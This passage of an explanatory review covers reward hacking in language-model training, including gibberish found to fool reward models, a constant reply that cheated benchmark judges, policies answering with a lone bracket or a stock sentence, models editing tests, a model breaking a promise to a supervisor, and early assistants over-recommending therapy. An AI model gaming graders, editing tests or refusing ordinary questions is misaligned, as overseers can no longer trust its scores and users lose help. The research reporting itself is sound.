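Xu also considers a policy he calls the "clever slacker", which maximises an incomplete reward and neglects whatever that reward omits. He proves that this policy is suboptimal for the full reward if some action is equally good for the incomplete reward and would do better on the omitted part. This follows almost directly from the definitions. It doesn't show that training will favour the slacker over a policy that does the whole job and scores equally well on the incomplete reward. That depends on other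 factors, such as which responses were more common before training.

### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can also raise a proxy reward without changing a model's weights, by picking the highest-scoring of several responses or by repeatedly revising the standing instructions in the prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system already in use whose revised prompt used the vocabulary that a language-model judge favoured. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

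The method that can move a model furthest from its original behaviour isn't necessarily the easiest to hack. Wahi shows this with a three-output counterexample, in which one set of policies reaches a KL divergence of 0.280 from the starting policy and another reaches only 0.013. The proxy can still overstate the true reward by more in the second set (0.4 compared with 0.33), because that set moves towards the output that the proxy overrates. Adding policies to a set can never reduce its largest possible overstatement, but a developer can't tell from this which policies a particular method will find.

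Wahi also gives a general limit on how much training can change the proxy's average error. If the errors all lie within a range of width M, the change is at most M · √(KL/2). With both rewards between 0 and 1, M is at most 2, so a KL divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 0.2. The policy that always gives an empty response has a divergence of 6.9, which gives a limit of 3.7. This is too loose to be useful, since the proxy can't overstate the true reward by more than 1 on this scale.

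These results are simple consequences of the definitions, and Wahi reports no new experiments with language models. An exact calculation with five made-up outputs shows why it matters which outputs the proxy misjudges. The starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, flexible optimisation of the probabilities raises the true reward to 0.67 before it falls to 0.40. Selecting the best of n samples raises it to 0.68, then lowers it to nearly 0.10 as n grows. A restricted method that stands in for prompt revision ends at 0.60, because it can't concentrate on the worst output.

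When the proxy instead overrates a worthless output that the starting policy already gives half the time, all three methods make things worse, and the restricted method ends at 0.04. As with the KL penalty, limiting how far a policy can move does little against faults that are already common at the start.

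## Do learned scorers give high marks to empty or meaningless text?

Some learned scorers give high marks to empty or meaningless text, but training favors blank responses only if they score higher than what the policy currently writes. Tests have found scorers that give blanks some credit but rank them well below real answers, and others that often rank blanks above real answers.

### Empty translations

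Some of the clearest measurements come from machine translation, where researchers have long used learned scorers to compare systems. COMET, one of the most popular, is a multilingual language model fine-tuned to predict the rating a person would give a translation, on a scale from 0 to 1. One version takes as input the source sentence, the translation and a human reference translation, and another omits the reference. COMET resembles a scalar reward model, except that it learns from ratings instead of comparisons.

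Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, gave both versions a file of blank lines in place of translations. They also scored a real system's output, fluent sentences that had nothing to do with the source, and those same sentences with the words shuffled. The average scores for two directions were:

| Text | English–German, with reference | German–English, with reference | English–German, no reference | German–English, no reference |
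|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real translation | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.794 |
| Blank | 0.335 | 0.353 | 0.315 | 0.537 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| Shuffled words | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.232 | 0.307 |

A human rater following the guidelines would score an empty translation 0, because it preserves none of the meaning. Zouhar and colleagues think COMET's training data probably contained no empty translations. COMET's score for an empty translation also varied with the source sentence, although an empty translation is equally useless for every source.

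The researchers also compared the scores line by line, because averages don't show how often a blank outscores the real translation. Over eight language directions, this happened in 21 of 12,861 cases when scoring used the reference and in 25 when it didn't. The highest rate was 8 in 550, or 1.5%, for German to English without a reference. A policy that already translates well would therefore rarely gain by outputting a blank. A very poor one might, since blanks scored higher than shuffled words in every column of the table.

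Google's MetricX, another learned scorer for translations, did much worse on blanks. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) paired translations with damaged versions and counted how often MetricX scored the undamaged one higher. When trained on human ratings alone, it scored the real translation above a blank in only 51% to 54% of pairs, barely better than chance, but above a string of random words in more than 99%. Adding a small number of artificial training examples, including blanks labelled with the worst possible score, raised the figure for blanks to between 94% and 97%.

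The previous year's version had already trained on artificial blanks, and it ranked every blank below the real translation. But it preferred a complete translation to one missing a sentence or a large part of the ending in only 58% of pairs, and a translation to the same translation written out twice in only 38%. So a scorer can learn to mark down blanks without learning to mark down incomplete answers. Juraska and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes Google's next version, which still adds artificial bad translations because the human ratings contain too few bad ones.

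COMET and MetricX were both trained on ratings from the same series of translation competitions, but they scored blanks very differently. The two tests used different translations, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, we would expect a difference like this if the ratings don't determine what a blank should score.

### When the score is a likelihood

The translation system that often scored the empty string highest used a different kind of score, the likelihood, which is the probability the system itself assigned to a translation. Stahlberg and Byrne found that exact search returned the empty translation for 51.8% of 2,169 sentences, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. For three other systems they tested, the rate was between 25.8% and 47.7%.

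The main system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, was 30.3 with ordinary search and 2.1 with exact search. Ruling out very short translations did not fix the problem, because many of the translations that exact search then chose were only 30% to 50% as long as the source.

*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) found the same effect in larger language models. LLaMA-7B's most likely response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. The figure was 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions.

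They also show that this can happen in a model with no errors. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a share ε of the training examples contains one of ten bad outputs instead, such as a blank. A perfect model then gives each good abstract a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad output a probability of ε/10. The bad outputs become the most likely ones when ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰, although the model would almost never produce them. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, ε would have to exceed one third. This fits Yoshida and colleagues' observation that when a fine-tuned model's most likely output was empty, the prompt was generally open-ended.

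None of this shows that reward models favour empty text. But likelihood matters when a developer builds it into the reward, as Khalifa and colleagues did in the experiment that ended with 10,000 copies of one sentence.

### One-token answers

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models for chatbots with a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. The test came close to scoring a blank response because the models' vocabularies include white space, control tokens and fragments of computer code.

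In one small reward model, versions of "love" scored up to about 4.6, while the lowest scores, below −9, went mostly to slurs and words for violence. Meaningless tokens therefore generally outscored offensive words but not good answers. A policy that often produced slurs could raise its reward by switching to white space, but a policy that could answer the question would lower its reward by doing so. The ten models ranked the tokens very differently, so this result may not hold for the others. A white-space token also isn't quite an empty response, because the reward model still has one token to score.

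### Gibberish found by search

In all of these tests, researchers chose the text in advance or scored a complete list. A search guided by the scorer can find much worse errors. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model against a reward model that ranked first on the benchmark RewardBench 2. A fixed scrambling step turned the language model's output into gibberish before the reward model scored it. They tried two kinds of scrambling and compared the results with GPT-5's answers to 100 prompts:

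| Text | Average score | Responses scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Optimised gibberish, first scrambling | +33.6 | 97.6% |
| Optimised gibberish, second scrambling | +43.8 | 100% |

On the Bradley–Terry scale, the highest-scoring gibberish's 26-point lead over GPT-5's answers would mean odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person prefers the gibberish.

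Unfamiliar text doesn't score well just for being unfamiliar, since the random tokens didn't score well. High-scoring gibberish is rare and had to be found by search. Before training, the scrambled output in the second setting averaged −18, although about 1% of it already outscored GPT-5's answers. A second reward model, built on a different language model, gave similar results: optimised gibberish averaged +16.9 and +14.8, GPT-5's answers +8.1 and random tokens −7.9.

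The high scores can also depend on length. For the first kind of scrambling, Zhang and colleagues also scored shortened versions of the responses. Versions of up to 1,792 tokens scored lower on average than GPT-5's answers. Adding the last 256 tokens raised the average score from about 7 to more than 30, so a test on shorter samples would have missed the problem.

It is less clear that an ordinary training run would produce such text. The scrambling step made strange text easy to produce, and there was no KL penalty. As a rough calculation of the penalty's effect, suppose the reference model gave each of 2,048 tokens a probability of 1 in 128,000, about the same as a random draw from the vocabulary. A policy that always produced one such text would have a KL divergence of about 24,000. At β = 0.01 the penalty would be 240 points, far more than the 26 points gained over GPT-5's answers. At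 β = 0.001 it would be 24 points, slightly less than the gain, so the training objective would favour the gibberish. The policy would still have to come across something like it by sampling.

### A constant reply that wins benchmarks

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested language-model judges with a program that gives the same reply to every prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge compares each reply with one from a strong GPT-4 model. The constant reply won 86.5% of these comparisons after a correction for length, while the best verified model won 57.5%. It also scored 83.0 out of 100 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, slightly above the best verified models on both.

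The reply imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, so the judge processed part of the reply as the task. The high mark is therefore weak evidence of how the judge rates empty or useless text. When Zheng and colleagues tried plain constant replies, including some containing self-praise, the GPT-4 judge gave them win rates below 1%.

With a smaller judge, Llama-3-8B, the handwritten version of the reply won only 2.9% of comparisons, perhaps because this judge is worse at following instructions, including misleading ones. An automated search then found a version that won 95.4%. A policy in training would be unlikely to find anything so elaborate by chance, but some judges have given high marks to responses because of something as simple as an added colon.

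### Verifiers that accept a single bracket

Reinforcement learning has also produced meaningless answers that score well, even without an attacker. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) studied verifiers for mathematics, first on a fixed set of answers and then in training. They measured precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts.

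Verifiers that follow handwritten rules had a precision above 99% but an average recall of 86%. For example, they may reject "45°" when the answer key has π/4. Recall was lower for answers from stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to match by rule. The researchers therefore added a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to check the answers that the rules had rejected. A policy trained with this combination averaged 57.3 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for one trained with the rules alone.

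They then fine-tuned the same language model to be a better verifier. On answers that the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. But after the policy had trained against this verifier for about 450 rounds, its reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks for its answers fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long strings of gibberish. Even its best checkpoint averaged only 55.6. On a second set of mathematics problems, the policy scored 55.5, while one trained with the rules alone scored 58.7. On science questions it scored 35.9%, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

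One example suggests how a bracket can pass. The correct answer was 0.3, and the policy had written only the bracket. The verifier's reasoning described this as a set containing 0.3 and treated it as equivalent to the correct answer. The verifier's prompt includes the correct answer, so the verifier could fill in what the policy had left out.

Huang and colleagues then tested a range of verifiers with 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. One kind, which they call "empty symbols", consists of single characters, so none of these probes was a truly empty answer. The table gives each verifier's recall on the answers that the rules had rejected, and how often it accepted the worthless ones:

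| Verifier | Recall | Single symbols | Gibberish | Average of all 13 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B model, writes reasoning | 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | 12.3% |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | 18.8% |
| General-verifier 1.5B, writes reasoning | 0.86 | 5.9% | 18.1% | 7.7% |
| xVerify 0.5B, gives only a verdict | 0.62 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| xVerify 3B, gives only a verdict | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

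The fine-tuned model accepts 18.8% of worthless answers and the smaller xVerify accepts 0.1%, although both have the same recall. Recall is therefore a poor measure of how easily a verifier can be fooled. Huang and colleagues suggest that discriminative verifiers like xVerify, which give a verdict directly, are more robust because they write no reasoning that a strange answer could disrupt. Larger verifiers also tend to be more robust, but not always. A general model with 72 billion parameters accepted 0.4% of the single symbols, while a version of it specialised in mathematics accepted 18.9%.

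When the researchers used the larger xVerify in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's for 550 steps, and the policy kept improving. This was a single experiment, so a longer run or a stronger policy might still expose a weakness.

The original 1.5B model accepted nearly a quarter of the single symbols in the probes, but the policy trained against it did not exploit this. Huang and colleagues think the policy wasn't strong enough to discover the weakness. A single symbol may also bring too little reward. In the xVerify run, the policy's average reward from real attempts was between about 0.43 and 0.56. A symbol that passes 24% of the time gets an average reward of only 0.24, which is worse than a real attempt at a typical problem but better than one at a problem the policy solves one time in ten. If so, such answers should first become common on the hardest problems.

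### Process reward models and the sentence with no mistakes

Process reward models score each step of a solution, which might seem to make an answer without content harder to reward. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of these models. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, and the last step's score is the reward. The Qwen model looks for the first mistake, and the lowest step score is the reward.

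Neither kind depended enough on the question. When the researchers paired solutions with unrelated questions, the average score fell by only 0.32 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork, on a scale from 0 to 1. (They describe Skywork as the more sensitive of the two, which doesn't match these averages.) When they removed the question, Qwen's average score fell by only 0.07.

They also searched for 100-token strings that raise the scores of faulty solutions. On the smaller Skywork model, one string raised the average score of solutions it had not been optimised on from 0.31 to 0.92. The search failed on Qwen, where the average fell from 0.29 to 0.25.

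Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small policy on hard competition problems, with one of the process reward models as its only reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the policy never solved more than about 4% of the problems. To find out what the reward model was responding to, the researchers took the trained policy's solutions to a different set of problems and reworded them without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy's average was 0.246, so wording accounts for 43% of the increase from training. The other 57% remained after rewording, but it can't reflect much improvement in solving problems either, because so few answers were correct.

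Qwen had resisted the search for token strings, but it failed faster in training. Within 100 steps, the reward reached 1.0, accuracy fell to zero, and the policy answered every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

That sentence contains no mistakes. Because the reward is the lowest score of any step, adding a step can lower it but never raise it, so the safest response stops before its first mathematical claim. This is a learned penalty-only reward, and its highest-scoring response is nearly as uninformative as a blank one. The policy was too weak to solve most of these problems, so its real attempts probably received low rewards. A stronger policy would have gained less from the empty sentence, but it could not have scored higher than 1.0 by solving the problem.

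## What do policies learn to produce when they exploit a reward model?

Most training runs fail less completely than the one against the Qwen process reward model. When a policy starts out reasonably good, its true reward usually rises for a while, because the reward model scores most ordinary responses correctly, and then falls. Researchers have measured this rise and fall in some detail and recorded what the policies were writing by the end.

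### How true reward rises and falls

Measuring true reward throughout a run takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by replacing human labellers with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the labels for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

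With both methods the gold score rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two short formulas fit the gold score R:

best-of-n sampling: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. R is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores and is 0 for the starting policy. Gao and colleagues fit the constants a and b (which they write as α and β) separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, a determines how steeply the score climbs, and b determines how soon it starts to fall.

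The score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b · log d − b, so the peak lies at log d = a/b − 1, and its height works out as b · d. Take a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, which are made-up values. Then log d = 1.5, so d is about 4.5, the KL divergence is about 20, and the gold score at the peak is 0.90. The rest of the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence | d | Gold score |
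|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 225 | 15 | −0.62 |

The top of this curve is fairly flat, so a run that stops at a divergence between 4 and 50 keeps at least four-fifths of the best possible gain. Beyond 148, the policy is worse than it was before training.

Larger proxy reward models gave better results. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of *a* for every reward model size, so a smaller *b* accounted for the whole improvement. In the example, lowering *b* from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 35 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.07.

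Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times made no difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, though the larger one gained less because it started from a higher gold score.

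Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The curves can't be used to compare the two methods at equal divergence, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain. Adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. It made the run settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping it early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

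Kwa and colleagues proved that true reward keeps rising when scoring errors are light-tailed and independent of it, so random errors of this kind would not alone explain the fall. For example, if the errors were normally distributed and varied as much as the gold score, the gold score would rise on average by half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, as in the earlier example with strange texts.

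*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had already found the same rise and fall with human judges. The researchers trained policies against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers compared each policy's summaries of Reddit posts with the reference summaries in the dataset. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labelers liked them less and less while the reward model predicted the opposite trend, until its scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. Optimising the learned reward still worked better than optimising ROUGE, a formula that counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. With ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

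This human evidence matters because a gold model can reveal only some kinds of error. The proxies were trained on the gold model's labels, so the curves don't measure any gap between what labelers choose and what designers want. Lambert's textbook describes another check, from 2022, in which researchers split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. When they optimised a policy against one model, its gains stopped carrying over to the other after about 150,000 training samples. This test would miss errors that both reward models share.

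### What later work confirmed and changed

Direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, produce the same kind of curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well as the formula, so these data support the general shape more than the exact formula.

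Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the role of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. It also explains why reward rises with the square root of the KL divergence, for which Korbak and colleagues had no Bayesian explanation. If the true rewards of possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of n responses averages about σ√(2 log n) above the mean when n is large. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of about log n, so the gain is about σ√(2 · KL).

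No other method can beat this in their model. For any positive number t, they show that

gain ≤ KL/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 · KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 · KL). At a divergence of 8, for example, both terms are 2σ, so the gain is at most 4σ.

The number of comparisons, M, also limits the gain. M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses and provide no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best response in the data that suits the prompt. If a share p of all responses suits any given prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises this limit only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. Developers should therefore let the divergence grow roughly with log M, because moving the policy further can't add to the gain and may lead to overoptimisation.

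Aouad and colleagues tested the data rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two logarithmic rules apart, but results from the larger proxies fit the square root of log M better. The researchers reweighted or selected existing samples and did not train a policy.

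The theory explains the rise and the limit, but it doesn't by itself explain the fall. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate from the data, so a policy's average proxy score always matches its average true score. The fall in real runs still depends on reward models that score some text too highly.

### Weddings and hotel reviews

These curves show how much true reward a policy loses, but not what it writes. That depends on what its particular scorer overrates.

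A well-known example in Dharna and colleagues' collection is a language model that was trained with a reward for positive sentiment and came to end its stories with a wedding party, whatever the prompt. This probably happened because the sentiment predictor was weak and scored weddings higher than other happy events. Suppose it gave a wedding 0.99 and a lost dog's return 0.97. When training maximises reward alone, that difference of 0.02 is enough for weddings to replace every other ending. The reward also didn't depend on whether the ending suited the story, so the same ending scored best for every prompt. The case is an anecdote, so it shows that this can happen but not how much training it takes.

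Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured a similar case in machine translation in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They fine-tuned translation systems on several automatic scores. For each source sentence, their method lists the system's likely translations, scores them, and shifts probability towards the better-scoring ones, much as reinforcement learning does. One of the scores came from BLEURT, a learned model that compares a translation with a human reference.

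After training on BLEURT, the English–German system often produced the same garbled German hotel review, which praised the location and the staff. Two versions of it, differing by one capital letter, made up 1,075 of 3,003 outputs on the test set. The system's BLEURT score had risen by 15%, while its BLEU score had fallen to zero. BLEURT gave the review 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against a sentence wishing someone sunshine. Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations because they score well against any reference.

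The hotel review probably came from the system's training corpus, which contained many hotel reviews and so made this kind of sentence easy to produce. BLEURT's training data came partly from the same source, which may be why it scored the review so highly. The result therefore required both an error in the scorer and a policy that could easily produce text that triggered it.

When trained on a different score, BARTScore, the German–English system repeated the word "Mallorca!" over and over. BARTScore is based on the probability that another language model assigns to a text, and repeated simple words are easy to predict. The same weakness made the empty string the most likely translation in some systems, but here the favoured output was long.

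Not every learned scorer caused a collapse. Training on COMET raised the COMET score by 13% and lowered BLEU by 15%, but it didn't produce universal translations. Even BLEURT caused no collapse when the system translated into English. Yan and colleagues used the same training method throughout, so these differences depend on the scorer and the language.

### Long answers and stock phrases

According to Wang and colleagues, the most common form of reward hacking is exploiting surface features such as length, politeness and formatting. Length is easy to exploit because longer answers are often better, up to a point, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. A policy can then raise its score by adding uninformative words. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been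 better.

The summarisation experiment measured this bias directly. Labelers made small edits that improved summaries, and the researchers checked how often the reward model preferred the edited versions. Over all edits, the largest reward model tested did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for people. For edits that also made the summary shorter, the figures were 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered people's preference for them by about 5 percentage points. After this adjustment, people still preferred the larger policy's summaries to the reference about 65% of the time, so length did not explain most of its advantage.

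A KL penalty does little to stop padding if the padding is ordinary text. Always adding the same hundred predictable tokens increases the penalty by only about 0.1 points at β = 0.01, as in the earlier hundred-token example, so padding is worthwhile whenever the reward model adds more than that for the extra tokens. In the direct alignment experiments, correcting for length changed the relation between divergence and win rate but did not prevent overoptimisation. Smaller models, and models held closer to the reference, relied more heavily on length.

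Stock phrases incur an even smaller penalty. One creative-writing policy trained by Raychev and colleagues began nearly all its outputs with the same line. If the reference model uses an opening once in a thousand responses, the penalty for always using it is 0.07 points at β = 0.01, the same as for constant silence in the joke example, however long the rest of the response is. If the reward model adds slightly more than that for the opening, using it every time raises the policy's total score. The same calculation applies to a stock closing. Unlike with the hotel review, the policy can still answer the question after a stock opening. The average quality of responses may barely fall, so someone who reads them one at a time could easily miss the repetition.

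### Repetition under a small judge

Language-model judges have their own weaknesses. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict what a person would say next in an everyday conversation. The judge, a copy of the same starting model, compared each prediction with the person's actual words and awarded up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the relevant information.

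The reward rose to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the policy wrote out its reasoning first, but the replies became much less like human conversation. They were far too long, restated details of the conversation, asked needless questions and sometimes repeated recent turns word for word. Some put several possible replies in parentheses.

The second part of the reward helps explain this. It gives credit for information that matches the person's reply and, as described, has no penalty for information that doesn't match. A policy that offers three possible replies therefore has three chances to include the right one. Unlike a penalty-only reward, which favours saying nothing, this reward favours including as much information as possible.

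Two annotators compared 100 of each model's replies with what the person had actually said. The untrained model won 36.5% of these comparisons, a model fine-tuned directly on human replies won 47.25%, and the policies trained against the judge won none. The sample is small, but the gap between these policies and the other two models is too large to be due to chance. The policies also gave people's actual replies a lower probability than before training, and the drop was much larger for the policy that wrote out its reasoning. In this experiment, reasoning made the policy better at exploiting the judge.

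The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that Gandhi and colleagues did not use in training because of its cost. The two judges' scores had correlated above 0.5 on 100 ordinary samples, but they diverged on the policy's later replies. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of the simpler tricks, but others then appeared. Nobody trained a policy against the stronger judge, so the experiment doesn't show whether that judge would have resisted exploits aimed at its weaknesses.

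### Answers without self-criticism

A grader can also be influenced too easily by a response's comments about itself. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) gave a model a two-part word puzzle. The model had to link two words, such as DEEP and NOWHERE, through a chain of other words in which each neighbouring pair appeared in a common phrase. It then had to list as many reasons as possible why each pair might be invalid. A language-model grader read the whole response and judged the pairs.

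An honest critique therefore makes the grader more likely to reject the answer. For the chain DEEP, DOWN, NOWHERE, it would say that "down nowhere" isn't a standard phrase, and the grader might then reject the pair. A response that exploits the grader instead declares every pair valid. The critique is much like a penalty-only reward, since an empty critique loses no points and anything added to it can lose some.

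In this test, Biddulph and Carroll had a second model repeatedly revise the standing instructions in the first model's prompt, keeping revisions that raised the reward, while the first model's weights stayed fixed. Responses without genuine self-criticism became more common, and the true reward fell. Part of that fall follows from how the true reward was defined, because half of it was a score for honest critique. The other half was a score for the word chain with all commentary removed.

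The model revising the instructions had also been told to look for exploits, so these runs don't show how often exploits would arise unprompted. However, reinforcement learning on the same set of tasks also produced policies that hacked often. The revised prompts usually described the exploit in plain language, which is an advantage over changed weights. Policies trained by reinforcement learning mentioned the exploit less consistently in their reasoning.

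### Hacking and reward-seeking

None of these results requires a policy to represent the grader, because training makes high-scoring text more probable whatever the reason for the score. There is no reason to think the story-writing model would stop writing about weddings if someone told it that they no longer scored well, and only further training would change that tendency.

Some models may instead act on their beliefs about what their grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on such beliefs. Reward-seeking can occur without hacking, because a model that follows a good grader's preferences behaves as its developers want. To tell whether a model is seeking reward, researchers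 have to change what it believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes too.

The method has three steps:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as articles and internal memos, which describe the grader as preferring one behaviour and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, as preferring the opposite.
2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
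3. Both copies get the same tasks. The more their behaviour follows the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model.

The documents describe only what the grader and the other authority prefer, never how AI models behave, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them. The two authorities have opposite preferences because a model that read only that graders like a certain coding style might conclude that users like it too, and adopt it to please users. Højmark and colleagues avoided putting the claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise that it is being tested.

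They applied this to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, which included no safety training. The first tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly, though the increase was uncertain on some sets. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply became better at absorbing any document.

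Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from documents saying that the grader rewards honesty, which made the model keep its word. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, also showed a small difference early in the run and a large one later.

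Training that rewards hacking also seems to increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to edit the tests. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned something broader than how to edit them.

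The evidence on how reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, using checkpoints without the safety training given to released models. Højmark and colleagues also had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and fine-tuning may have changed the models in unintended ways. When they tested the method on models trained to please a known authority, it mostly identified the right authority. It did less well with the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

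If the result holds more widely, a policy could exploit a scorer in a way that Gao and colleagues' curves don't cover. Ordinary reinforcement learning can only strengthen an exploit after the policy has sampled it, but a reward-seeking model could produce one as soon as it learns what the grader rewards. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that can.

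## When do trained models refuse, shorten their answers or say almost nothing?

Researchers have documented many models that produce almost nothing useful after training, but nearly all of them still write some text. They refuse, write a stock opener and stop, or cut their answers to a few tokens. None of the training runs described so far ended with a policy that gave only empty responses because a learned model scored them as inoffensive. The detoxified GPT2-XL model gave empty responses only some of the time. This doesn't contradict the argument that empty responses score best under a penalty-only reward, because developers rarely use such a reward alone. The joke example also suggests that bland answers and refusals would become common long before empty responses did.

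Near-silent responses have different causes. Some rewards favour abstaining, and some judge models score a stub as if it were an answer. In other runs, answers get shorter even though the scorer grades every response correctly.

### Rewards that favour refusing

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that many early versions of Anthropic's assistant very frequently gave the same exaggerated responses to every remotely sensitive question. For example, the models recommended therapy and professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all. The researchers don't report a rate, but they say this greatly limited the models' usefulness.

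The reward model had learned from two sets of comparisons. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one, which the researchers treated as the worse response.

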